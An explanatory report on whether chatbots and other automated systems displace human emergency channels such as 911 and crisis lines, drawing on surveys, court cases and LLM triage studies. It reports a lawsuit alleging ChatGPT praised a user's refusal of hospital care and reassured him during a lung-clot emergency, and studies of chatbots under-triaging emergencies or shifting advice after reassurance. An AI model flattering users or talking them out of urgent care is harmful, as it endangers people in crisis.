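# Automated systems displacing existing human safety channels during emergencies

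## Emergency channels and how an automated system can displace them

In most emergencies, people get help from other people. They dial an emergency number, call a crisis line, find a member of staff, or follow a written emergency procedure. Automated systems such as chatbots, online symptom checkers and alarms now exist alongside these channels. Whether they make people safer depends a good deal on what happens to the older channels. Suppose a woman who lives alone in an American city wakes at two in the morning feeling pressure in her chest. She has a chatbot on the phone by her bed.

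The standard advice for her is to call 911, the US emergency number. The American Heart Association, in *Warning Signs of a Heart Attack*, urges people to call even if they are unsure, partly because an ambulance crew can begin treatment when it arrives. The chatbot's effect depends on what she would have done without it. She may have been about to call 911 and typed out her symptoms instead, which delays the call by minutes and may prevent it if the reply is reassuring. She may have assumed the feeling was indigestion, and she calls because the reply told her to. Or she may have asked only because asking is so easy, and would otherwise have gone back to sleep, in which case even a poor answer leaves her roughly where she would have been anyway.

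The chatbot could say the same words on all of these nights, but their effect on her safety would differ because it depends on what would have happened to her without the chatbot. Nobody can determine this counterfactual from a transcript, which is the main reason the subject is hard to study.

### What human safety channels offer

A human safety channel is an established way to get help from people in an emergency, such as an emergency number, a crisis line, on-site staff or a manual procedure. The fallback is the human safety channel that people or operators would use if the automated system were absent or failed. For the woman with chest pain, the fallback is 911. On a hospital ward with automatic monitors, it is a nurse going from bed to bed to check on patients, and in a factory with an automatic shutdown, it may be an operator with a printed checklist.

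Someone who calls 911 reaches a trained call-taker. Many centres use protocols, which are set sequences of questions that help call-takers send the right responders to the right address. Many call-takers can also explain step by step how to give CPR or help a person who is choking, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the National 911 Program, a US federal office. Counsellors at the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the national US line for people in emotional distress, ask about the caller's safety, listen, and try to resolve the crisis during the contact itself, according to *988 Frequently Asked Questions* from the federal mental health agency SAMHSA. SAMHSA directs people with chest pain to 911 because the pain could be a panic attack or an acute medical emergency.

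Location matters almost as much as the conversation. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, requires mobile carriers to pass on all 911 calls and sets accuracy standards for the accompanying location data. Article 109 of the EU's communications code, *Emergency communications and the single European emergency number*, similarly requires free access to the number 112, an appropriate answer to every call, and the caller's location without delay. It places the duty to connect people on services that let them call ordinary phone numbers, which describes a phone company much better than a chatbot. Some human channels also lack precise location data, including the 988 line. In the rare case of an immediate risk to life, a 988 counsellor has to contact 911, which may then ask the carrier for the caller's precise location.

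A 911 centre can also send responders, which software usually cannot do on its own. The National 911 Program warns app developers to confirm that they have the technical ability and legal authority to contact 911 for a user, and adds that an app may work in one place and be useless or illegal in another. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that alerts a person the user chose in advance when a conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm. Trained staff review each case before the alert goes out, and aim to do so in under an hour. The friend or relative who receives the alert then has to decide what to do. OpenAI presents the feature as an addition to crisis services, not a replacement for them.

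Emergency services do not all owe callers the same duty to respond. In England the Court of Appeal, in *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors* (2000), upheld a ruling against the London Ambulance Service for arriving late after it had accepted a call. The judges treated ambulances as part of the health service, unlike the police and fire brigades, whose primary obligation is to the public at large. The case also shows how an emergency channel's assurances can displace an alternative, although no machine was involved. A doctor at the home of a woman with an asthma attack asked for an ambulance at 16:25. The control room twice gave assurances that it was minutes away, but it came at 17:05. The doctor testified that, had she known of a 40-minute wait, she would probably have asked the patient's husband to drive. Had he done so, the patient would have reached hospital before her breathing stopped.

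An earlier ruling in the same case had observed that carers normally stop looking for other transport once an ambulance service agrees to come. The High Court's *Sherratt v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police* (2018) reviewed a comparable finding about a mother who had called 999, the British emergency number, because she feared for her daughter. The first judge found that without the assurance she received, the mother would have taken other steps, such as calling an ambulance herself or going to the house. That judge also noted that a service does not become responsible merely by answering a call; there must be something more, such as an assurance on which somebody relies. A soothing reply from a chatbot can similarly lead people to drop their other options, even though no help is coming.

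Human channels also fail, and a fair comparison has to consider how they actually perform, including in the middle of the night. SAMHSA puts the typical wait for a 988 counsellor at under a minute, but waits vary between centres and with the time of day, and the National 911 Program says that non-emergency calls overload the 911 system. Cost can also be a barrier. The call itself is generally free, but the care that follows may not be. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), the physician Robert Wachter gives the difficulty of affording and reaching care as a reason for consulting AI.

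Stigma and a wider reluctance to involve other people can also keep people from using emergency channels. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), on people who turn to chatbots with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, describes users who want much of what a clinician does without the institution's procedures, its reporting obligations or the strain of dealing with another person. Johnson County's *911 Caller Tips*, from a local emergency service, warns that people are slow to call and may not recognise a medical emergency.

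### The ways displacement happens

Displacement is any loss of use, capacity or vigilance that an automated system causes in a human safety channel. The definition is deliberately broad because a crisis line, for example, can lose callers, counsellors or the alertness of staff on shift. These losses have different causes and remedies.

People often turn to an automated system first, even though the emergency line is still open and unchanged. A woman with chest pain, for example, might ask a chatbot because it is at hand, answers at once and commits her to nothing. She then calls the emergency line later or not at all.

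Elsewhere, callers must go through an automated system before they can reach a person. New Orleans does this only when all the human call-takers are busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. An AI tool then checks whether the call is about the same crash and passes the caller to a person if it is not, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). Health services have broader reasons for using automated systems this way. *The place of digital triage in a complex healthcare system*, an Australian interview study, lists managing demand, improving access after hours, and replacing staff or relying on cheaper ones among the usual motives. How well these systems work in an emergency depends largely on how quickly a caller with an unusual problem can get past them.

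Automation can also displace a human safety channel while all the staff remain in place. Automation complacency is when people who have come to rely on an automated system monitor it less closely. A nurse whose ward monitors have been right for months may look in on patients less often. Automation bias is when people follow a machine's advice, or rely on the absence of an alarm, over other available evidence. For example, the nurse may see that a patient is grey and sweating but carry on because no alarm has sounded. In both cases, the hospital still formally has its human fallback, and its staffing figures don't show that the fallback has weakened.

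Finally, the human service may weaken. Managers who see fewer calls may cut posts. An organisation with a chatbot may close its helpline while demand is still high, as a US eating disorder charity did in 2023. Volunteers may stop coming after turning out for many false automatic alarms. Staff who handle only the cases a machine passes on get less practice at other work, including the tasks they would have to take over if the machine broke down. This kind of displacement can reinforce the others. If enough people ask a chatbot first, the helpline gets fewer calls and managers may cut its budget. If they do, the remaining callers wait longer, which gives people more reason to try the chatbot first.

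### Diversion, bridging, duplicated use and new demand

Loss of use seems the easiest part of displacement to count, but call numbers alone can be badly misleading. Diversion is displacement in which a person who would have used the human channel uses the automated system instead. Bridging is the opposite effect, in which the automated system leads a person to human help they would not otherwise have sought. If a chatbot diverts a hundred callers from an emergency line and bridges another hundred to it, the line receives as many calls as before, even though a hundred people who would have called did not.

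NHS 111 is the English telephone line for urgent problems that are not life-threatening. The health service kept the phone line and added an online version, partly in the hope of reducing calls. Simpson, Jacques and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Measuring the impact introducing NHS 111 online had on the NHS 111 telephone service* that a new service may redirect activity from the old one, but may also increase demand, because people use both services or because people who would have used neither now come forward.

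| | Without the system | With the system | Calls to the human channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | The person calls | The person asks the system and does not call | Fewer |
| Bridging | The person does not call | The system leads the person to call | More |
| Duplicated use | The person calls | The person asks the system and also calls | The same, though some come later |
| New demand | The person seeks no help | The person asks the system, and sometimes calls too | The same or more |

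The categories overlap when a call would never have come without the system, since it is bridging for the caller and new demand for the call-taker. Whether such a call is useful depends on whether the caller needed help. New cars in the EU carry eCall, which, as the European Commission explains, dials 112 automatically after a serious crash and sends the vehicle's location, so an unconscious driver still gets an ambulance. By contrast, many older mobile phones have a feature that dials 911 automatically, and the FCC warns that accidental calls can draw responders away from real emergencies.

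Much of the hope for chatbots is that they will connect people to human help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), on the use of conversational AI in mental health crises, argues that turning to a chatbot is itself a way of seeking help, and that chatbots could form a bridge to human support. The child safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) mostly wanted chatbots to act as a liaison between young people and human helpers. Several also thought a chatbot was better than nothing for a child with nobody to turn to. Chatbots would make this connection through crisis routing, which means detecting that a person is in danger and directing them to human help. The simplest form is displaying a phone number. A warm handoff is more demanding because the first helper stays until the human service has taken over.

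### Standalone performance and net safety

Emergency call-takers, nurses and symptom checkers all perform triage, sorting cases by how urgently they need care. The result is a disposition, the action they choose or advise, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Under-triage is judging a case less urgent than it is, and over-triage is judging it more urgent. Researchers can give an automated system a set of written cases, compare its dispositions with those of doctors, and count both kinds of error. The system's standalone performance is how well it does by itself on such a test.

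Net safety is the difference in outcomes between a world with the system and the same world without it. It can differ greatly from standalone performance. Suppose a chatbot correctly sends 95 out of 100 people with heart attacks to emergency care. If all 100 would have called 911 unprompted, the chatbot has delayed 95 of them by a few minutes and may have kept the other five at home. If all 100 would have gone back to sleep, the same chatbot may have brought as many as 95 to hospital, assuming they followed its advice, which a test on written cases cannot establish.

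Whether a system is good enough depends on what it replaces. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* argues that symptom checkers are an inferior substitute for seeing a physician but probably an improvement on a web search. Two opinions in Riddle's report can look like a disagreement, but they also seem to rest on different comparisons. Wachter called the advice from AI tools "substantially better than nothing", while Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor at Harvard who studies AI, discouraged people from using them to triage emergencies. Someone with no realistic access to care may have few alternatives to the advice, but a person with crushing chest pain and a working phone can call 911.

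Some of the harm also affects people outside the conversation. A chatbot that sends everybody with chest pain to hospital will hardly ever miss a heart attack and will do very well on a test that counts only missed emergencies, but an ambulance on its way to someone with a pulled muscle is unavailable for the next call. If a city employs fewer call-takers because software handles the routine work, people who have never used the software also wait longer, and no test of the software's answers would measure that delay.

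## Why people in an emergency turn to a chatbot first

More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). About one in four of its more than 800 million regular users does so each week. These totals include questions about paperwork as well as symptoms such as chest pain, and in the United States alone, people send nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance. The number of these questions that involve emergencies is unknown.

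OpenAI also surveyed American adults, and three in five said they had used AI tools for their health or healthcare in the past three months. Dodds, in *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds*, adds that 55% of these people had used AI to check or explore symptoms, or about a third of all American adults. These figures come from the company that makes ChatGPT, and "symptoms" can include minor complaints such as a sore throat as well as possible emergencies such as a numb arm.

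Many people ask chatbots questions on behalf of someone else. In October 2026, US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare, according to an OpenAI estimate in EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). A chatbot can therefore influence relatives and bystanders as well as patients, and in an emergency a relative or bystander may decide whether to call for help. In both English court cases, *Kent* and *Sherratt*, the caller was someone other than the person in danger.

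*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate will miss people who only hint at their intentions, and it may include some who were never in danger. It also doesn't show how many of the 1.2 million called a crisis line as well, or would have called one without ChatGPT.

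The same paper cites estimates that 72% of US teenagers have used AI tools as companions and that about 28% of adults use AI as a personal therapist. It also cites surveys suggesting that 49% of Americans with mental health concerns have used chatbots for psychological support. The teenage figure needs particular caution because the work cited for it appears from its title to be a research agenda on AI companions. Companionship also includes much more than seeking help in a crisis.

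### When and where people ask

OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a way to fill gaps in care. It reports that seven in ten health conversations in the US take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people turn to ChatGPT because clinics are closed. Those nine hours are less than 40% of a day, so more than 60% of conversations would fall outside them even if they were spread evenly around the clock.

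Clinic hours matter more when someone is unsure whether there is an emergency than when the emergency is obvious, because 911 is available all night. A woman who feels pressure in her chest at two in the morning might be happy to ask her own doctor, but the clinic is closed.

Distance from care explains less than one might expect about why people turn to chatbots. OpenAI examined four weeks of messages from "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, and counted over 580,000 health messages a week. But these places accounted for only about 4% of health messages in Wyoming, the state with the highest share, and less than 1% in most states. A chatbot may still be very useful to people who are far from a hospital.

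### The reasons people give

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* reports a survey of people who had used an AI system during a mental health crisis. Researchers from several US universities, Microsoft and the non-profit Mental Health America asked them why they chose a chatbot over a person, which usage figures cannot show. The researchers recruited adults in the US through Mental Health America's website and newsletter in May and June 2025. The 53 people whose answers passed the researchers' checks each described the most memorable time they had used AI in a crisis. The researchers also interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and the rest advocates for groups such as young people and rural communities.

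The survey defined a crisis broadly, as an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning. About 40% of respondents had turned to the chatbot after a distressing event in a relationship, 28% because an existing condition had worsened, and 25% because life in general had become too much. Only four people, or 8%, described themselves as actively suicidal at the time. The results therefore apply more to acute distress than to immediate danger to life.

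Thirty-three percent of respondents said they feared other people would judge them, 32% said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time, and 26% said they did not want to be a burden.

Some people who cited lack of access to human help had a regular therapist, who was presumably asleep or with another client. One clinician remarked that crises can happen outside a therapist's office hours. Crisis lines stay open at night, but respondents still found a chatbot easier to reach. One wrote that ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort." For some of these people, "no access" probably meant that the person they wanted was unavailable, although a stranger on a helpline would have answered.

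Fear of judgement could be realistic. One respondent was distressed about being LGBTQ+, had not come out to family or friends, and lived in what they described as a homophobic area. Others had fallen out with the person they would normally have talked to. A respondent whose only support was a boyfriend said, "It was him I was having problems with".

More than half of the survey's respondents (52.8%) had never tried a helpline. Of the roughly 25 who had, only three said they were often or always likely to use one in a crisis, whereas 32 of all 53 respondents said so of AI. Only 7.5% had never turned to friends in a crisis, and 15.1% had never turned to family. So without the chatbot, most of these people would probably have talked to someone they knew, or to no one, more often than they would have called a helpline.

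People rated their likelihood of calling a helpline after they had already started using AI. Some may have avoided helplines all along, while others may have lost interest because the chatbot was easier. Only the second group would count as diversion, and a survey taken at a single point in time cannot separate the two.

### What they did afterwards

Respondents used the chatbot mainly to vent (44%), and less often to ask for advice (19%) or information (11%). The survey's closest case to the woman with chest pain was a respondent seeking information, who had a heart rate of 200 for the first time and asked ChatGPT what was causing it and when to go to hospital.

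After the conversation, 60% of respondents took what the researchers call an evidence-based positive action, a step that research supports when people help each other through a crisis. Some 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, such as a breathing exercise, while 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. The chatbot therefore led at most 38% of respondents, about 20 people, to human help, and some of them would surely have talked to someone anyway. One respondent called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" because it helped them through the night until they could call their regular therapist in the morning. Without the chatbot, they might have made the same call after a much worse night, or they might not have got that far.

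No respondent reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One person grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep. In all, 16% went to sleep after the conversation. The researchers interpret this as a sign that any intention to do harm had eased. That is plausible, but the frustrated respondent seems to have simply given up.

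The researchers conclude that referrals to helplines do not lead users to call them, and they link this to earlier findings that helpline notices on search engines do little to increase calls. The way a chatbot makes the referral may matter a good deal. The survey was also small. Even in a random sample, finding no callers among 53 respondents would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. If 5% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate called a crisis line because of ChatGPT, that would be 60,000 callers a week. There is no evidence in the survey that the number is that high, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

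### What a survey of AI users leaves out

The survey included only people who had used AI in a crisis, so it is unsurprising that 89% described AI as often or always available. This selection also means the survey cannot show what proportion of people in crisis turn to a chatbot, or how AI users differ from people who call a helpline straight away. Helpline callers were included only if they had also used AI on another occasion.

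About 79% of respondents were somewhat or extremely satisfied with the conversation they described, and the average score was 4.1 out of 5. People who had a good experience may be more willing to spend 45 minutes writing about it. Anyone who died after a conversation with a chatbot could not respond, and someone whose crisis ended in hospital may not have wanted to go over it again. Satisfaction is also a weak guide to safety, because someone a chatbot has wrongly reassured may be very satisfied at the time.

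The researchers recruited respondents through a mental health organisation's website and newsletter, so respondents had probably looked for help before and knew something about what was available. About 70% were 35 or under, and a third had household incomes below $30,000. Nobody was under 18, though the researchers interviewed advocates for young people. To protect people's privacy, the researchers did not ask for transcripts, so the accounts rely on memory.

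The most important gap for assessing displacement is that the researchers did not count how many people would have gone elsewhere if they hadn't used AI. They asked whether people had considered other sources of support and reported the reasons for choosing AI. Even a count would have relied on people guessing, months later, what they would have done at the time.

### An alleged case of delayed care

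Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. He says ChatGPT kept him from hospital while blood clots were forming in his lungs. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* says the case is reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. His lawyers set out his account in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), which gives only his side.

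By that account, doctors had let him down before he used a chatbot. He fell ill in 2022 and saw several doctors, who largely dismissed his symptoms. He spent many hours researching them online and wasn't diagnosed until 2024, when he learned he had a gut disorder and chronic inflammation of the prostate. He began using ChatGPT that June, at first for everyday questions. In October, when he asked why his thigh kept going numb, it still advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers say such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer and more personal.

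On June 8, 2025, he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to leave the pulpit. Church staff called an emergency crew, who examined him and said he appeared stable. He went home and described the episode to ChatGPT, which told him to take it easy. Over the next few weeks he stayed mostly in a recliner, and he alleges that ChatGPT encouraged this and attributed his dizziness to dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure.

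Two days after the church episode, he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. From the floor, he sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his chair, and it gave him instructions for shuffling back. He could have called 911 with the phone in his hand.

Other people did urge him to get help, and his wife is a registered nurse. In June he told ChatGPT that members of his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and it called his choice "incredibly brave". On July 13, hours after ChatGPT had assured him that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous, he developed chest pain and shortness of breath and called 911 himself. Hospital staff found massive clots in both lungs. His doctors concluded that immobility had caused them, and said that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness.

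In Tech Justice Law's press release *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says that he had serious symptoms for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment, according to BHRRC's *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The day after Winters sued, OpenAI released a feature that lets US users connect their medical records to ChatGPT, announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Users may take Pusateri's warning less seriously once ChatGPT has their medical records.

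If the account is accurate, this looks like diversion, because people around Winters were telling him to go to hospital and he repeatedly asked a chatbot instead. But it is hard to say what he would have done without the chatbot. He had long been frustrated with doctors, and an emergency crew had just told him that he appeared stable. He might have stayed at home and searched the internet, as he had for years, or his wife and his church might have persuaded him to go within days. A hospital might then have found smaller clots in June, or sent him home.

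Winters called 911 once the emergency was unmistakable. The alleged harm occurred during the five weeks before, when his symptoms were worrying but ambiguous. People are probably most open to a chatbot's influence at this stage. A record of emergency calls would show only that he called, not that he might have gone to hospital weeks earlier.

### Why single cases cannot show how common diversion is

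OpenAI's report describes a case that points the other way. Ayrin Santoso, who lives in San Francisco, asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family had blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother checked her blood pressure, found it was high and went to hospital, and later recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. If the account is complete, this is bridging, because the family had already settled on a harmless explanation.

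Winters's lawyers chose one of these stories and OpenAI the other. Both may be true, but neither shows how often such things happen. If one in a million of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each day put off urgent care because of the answer, that would be 40 people a day. If one in ten thousand did, it would be 4,000. The Winters case is compatible with either rate, and the Santoso case is also compatible with a wide range of rates for bridging.

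More lawsuits would probably add little useful evidence. *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (CBS News, October 2026) covers another suit against OpenAI, from a man who says ChatGPT helped him choose medications and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. That suit concerns treatment over time, not a delayed emergency call. Cases reach court when the user survives or leaves relatives who can find the conversation, and when a lawyer thinks the case is worth taking, while people whom a chatbot sent to hospital in time have no reason to sue.

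### Taking people from human help or reaching those it missed

All this could mean that chatbots draw people away from human help they would otherwise have used, or that chatbots mostly reach people who had no human help. The answer may well differ between kinds of help.

The survey suggests that chatbots divert few people from crisis lines, because most respondents had never called one and few said they were likely to. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* cites a consistent finding that half of US adults who need mental health services never receive any treatment. But the survey did not cover under-18s or people who had regularly called crisis lines and never used AI. Diversion may be more common among people who used to call and have since found something easier.

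It is more plausible that chatbots divert people from friends, family and ordinary doctors. Most respondents had turned to friends or family before, and some had therapists. Convenience and the fear of being judged or being a burden can influence even someone who has other people to turn to. Before chatbots, a person who feared being judged might have told no one, or might have overcome the fear and called a friend. The second possibility is easy to forget because nobody records conversations that didn't happen. An advocate who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder argued that human contact is worth more because it is harder than turning to ChatGPT.

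There is very little evidence on chatbot use during heart attacks, strokes and other sudden physical emergencies. The survey covered mental health, OpenAI's figures do not separate emergencies from other questions, and Winters had symptoms for weeks before he was in obvious danger.

If chatbots were drawing large numbers of people away from 911 or 988, calls should fall as chatbot use grows, all else being equal. Neither OpenAI's figures nor the survey tracks calls, so they don't show whether call volumes have changed with chatbot use. A change would also be hard to interpret, because people who call at a chatbot's suggestion offset those who use a chatbot instead of calling, and because calls rise and fall with publicity and the number of people in trouble.

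Both readings can also be true of the same person at different times. The researchers distinguish between a chatbot that helps someone towards human support and one that becomes a substitute for it, but they admit that the two can be hard to tell apart. Winters says that at first doctors had failed him and he wanted answers. A year later he had a nurse in the house and a congregation telling him to go to hospital, and he was asking ChatGPT whether they were right.

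## Whether chatbot advice gets people to emergency care

A chatbot can get someone to hospital in an emergency only if the person mentions the symptoms that matter, the chatbot recognises the danger and gives clear advice, and the person acts on it. Most researchers test only how the chatbot performs on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when members of the public use the chatbot and decide what to do.

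### A trial with members of the public

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person at home with symptoms, with causes ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions worth considering. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. These are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

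When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the level of care about as well as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

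The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Newer models may well be better at recommending the right level of care, which the models on their own got wrong more than 40% of the time. Better medical knowledge would help less with identifying conditions, since the models on their own already did that in almost every case.

The results are averages across all ten scenarios, including the cold and a case of hay fever, so they do not show how many emergencies people missed. Most of the control group searched the web, so the trial suggests that replacing a search with a 2024 chatbot made little difference to people's decisions. It does not show what happens when a chatbot replaces a call to NHS 111 or 999.

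### What people type

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Other participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steer a model towards an explanation the person already has in mind. One participant seems to have held back information on purpose, to check whether the model's suggestions fitted it.

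Because of these gaps, the models mentioned a relevant condition between 66% and 73% of the time in conversation with participants, compared with about 95% when they were given the whole scenario. People without medical training often don't know which symptoms matter. The woman who wakes with pressure in her chest might tell a chatbot that she ate late and slept badly but leave out the ache in her arm because it seems unrelated, whereas a doctor or 911 call-taker would ask about it.

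Chatbots can ask patients for more information, but they often don't when they should. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) presents 500 cases in which a patient reveals information in stages. At each stage, a model should do one of four things: ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models and instructed them to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the answers did so. Models often recommended care before they had enough information to choose a level. This mistake is fairly safe for someone who turns out to be having a heart attack, but it sends other people to a doctor unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases and also classified the answers, so its weaknesses could have affected both.

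Bean and colleagues tested a much cheaper alternative to human participants by having an LLM play the patient in their ten scenarios. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57% of the time, well above the rate for human participants, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. They were also unnaturally consistent, with all ten right or all ten wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Medical exam questions were no better a guide to how people would do. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

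### What ChatGPT Health advised in emergencies

A model can also give bad advice when it has all the facts. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of these 60 written cases in 16 variants, which gave 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as poor insurance, and whether someone had commented on how serious the symptoms were.

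ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Half of the vignettes had a single right answer. On these, it was right in 93% of semi-urgent and 77% of urgent responses, but only 48% of emergency and 35% of non-urgent ones. In the other 33 of the 64 emergency responses, it under-triaged the patient by advising a visit to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the other 65% of non-urgent responses, it advised more care than the patient needed, mostly a routine appointment and never the emergency department.

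Those 64 emergency responses cover only two illnesses. One patient was having an asthma attack that four uses of a rescue inhaler had not relieved. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health missed the asthma emergency in 28 of 32 responses and DKA in 5 of 32. In the asthma case, it identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

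The researchers separately ran 128 prompts about four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department every time. Including these responses in the main result would have lowered the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither percentage estimates how many real emergencies ChatGPT Health missed, because that depends on which emergencies people ask it about. ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with well-known warning signs but was less reliable when the danger came from how the illness was likely to progress.

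### When someone else says it is nothing

Some of the prompts included another person's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". These statements had a significant effect only in the borderline vignettes, where doctors accepted either of two neighbouring dispositions. ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with such a statement and in eight of 240 (3.3%) without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), meaning that the odds of a shift were 11.7 times as high with such a statement. The counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes.

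Some of the added statements were false alarms instead of false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, so the figure of 11.7 does not mean that a dismissive friend makes ChatGPT Health about twelve times as likely to keep a patient at home. Of the 32 shifts with a statement, 30 stayed within the range that the doctors had accepted. Reassurance from a friend may therefore change the advice in a borderline case, but the study gives no good evidence that it makes ChatGPT Health miss a clear emergency. The study also found no significant effects of race, sex or obstacles to care, although its sample was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

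### How the answer format changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. People having asthma attacks do not normally ask a chatbot to choose from lettered options. OpenAI objected to the single-prompt design. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built ChatGPT Health for longer conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions.

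Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the evaluation format affects triage results. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they ran two studies on other leading models. The first used 17 new scenarios that LLMs drafted under a doctor's direction. Five models chose an acceptable level of care 63.6% of the time with exam-style prompts, and 70.1% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in their own words.

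In the asthma scenario, changing only the answer format had a far larger effect. When the models had to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts, GPT-5.2 in four and Gemini 3 Flash in six. All three recommended it every time when they could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

The second study used the 60 original vignettes and varied the wording and the answer format separately. This time, patient-style messages with free-form answers produced the worst results.

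| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable disposition, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues reported only the first study and argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They now say this does not hold in general. The second study deserves more weight because it used the original cases and kept the medical facts the same across formats, while the first changed several things at once.

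The answers behind the 50% in the bottom row were often quite good, even though the figure is close to the original 52%. For the DKA patient without test results, the models typically said that this looked like DKA and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. A patient who followed this advice could easily have been in hospital that evening, but the two LLM judges, which had to reduce each answer to one of the four dispositions, often chose "within 24 to 48 hours".

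The answer format seems to matter mainly when a model selects its answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of three small open models. They could read a case's urgency from those internal workings about equally well whichever answer format the model had to use.

The models struggled with the symptom-only asthma case in every format. Even with the original prompt, the six models sent that patient to the emergency department in only four of 12 attempts. A doctor who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the patient needed to go. But Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose three doctors had worked from published guidelines, wrote that no experienced clinician would delay such a patient. One doctor's dissent does not overturn their judgement, but some apparent model errors may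 reflect disagreement between doctors.

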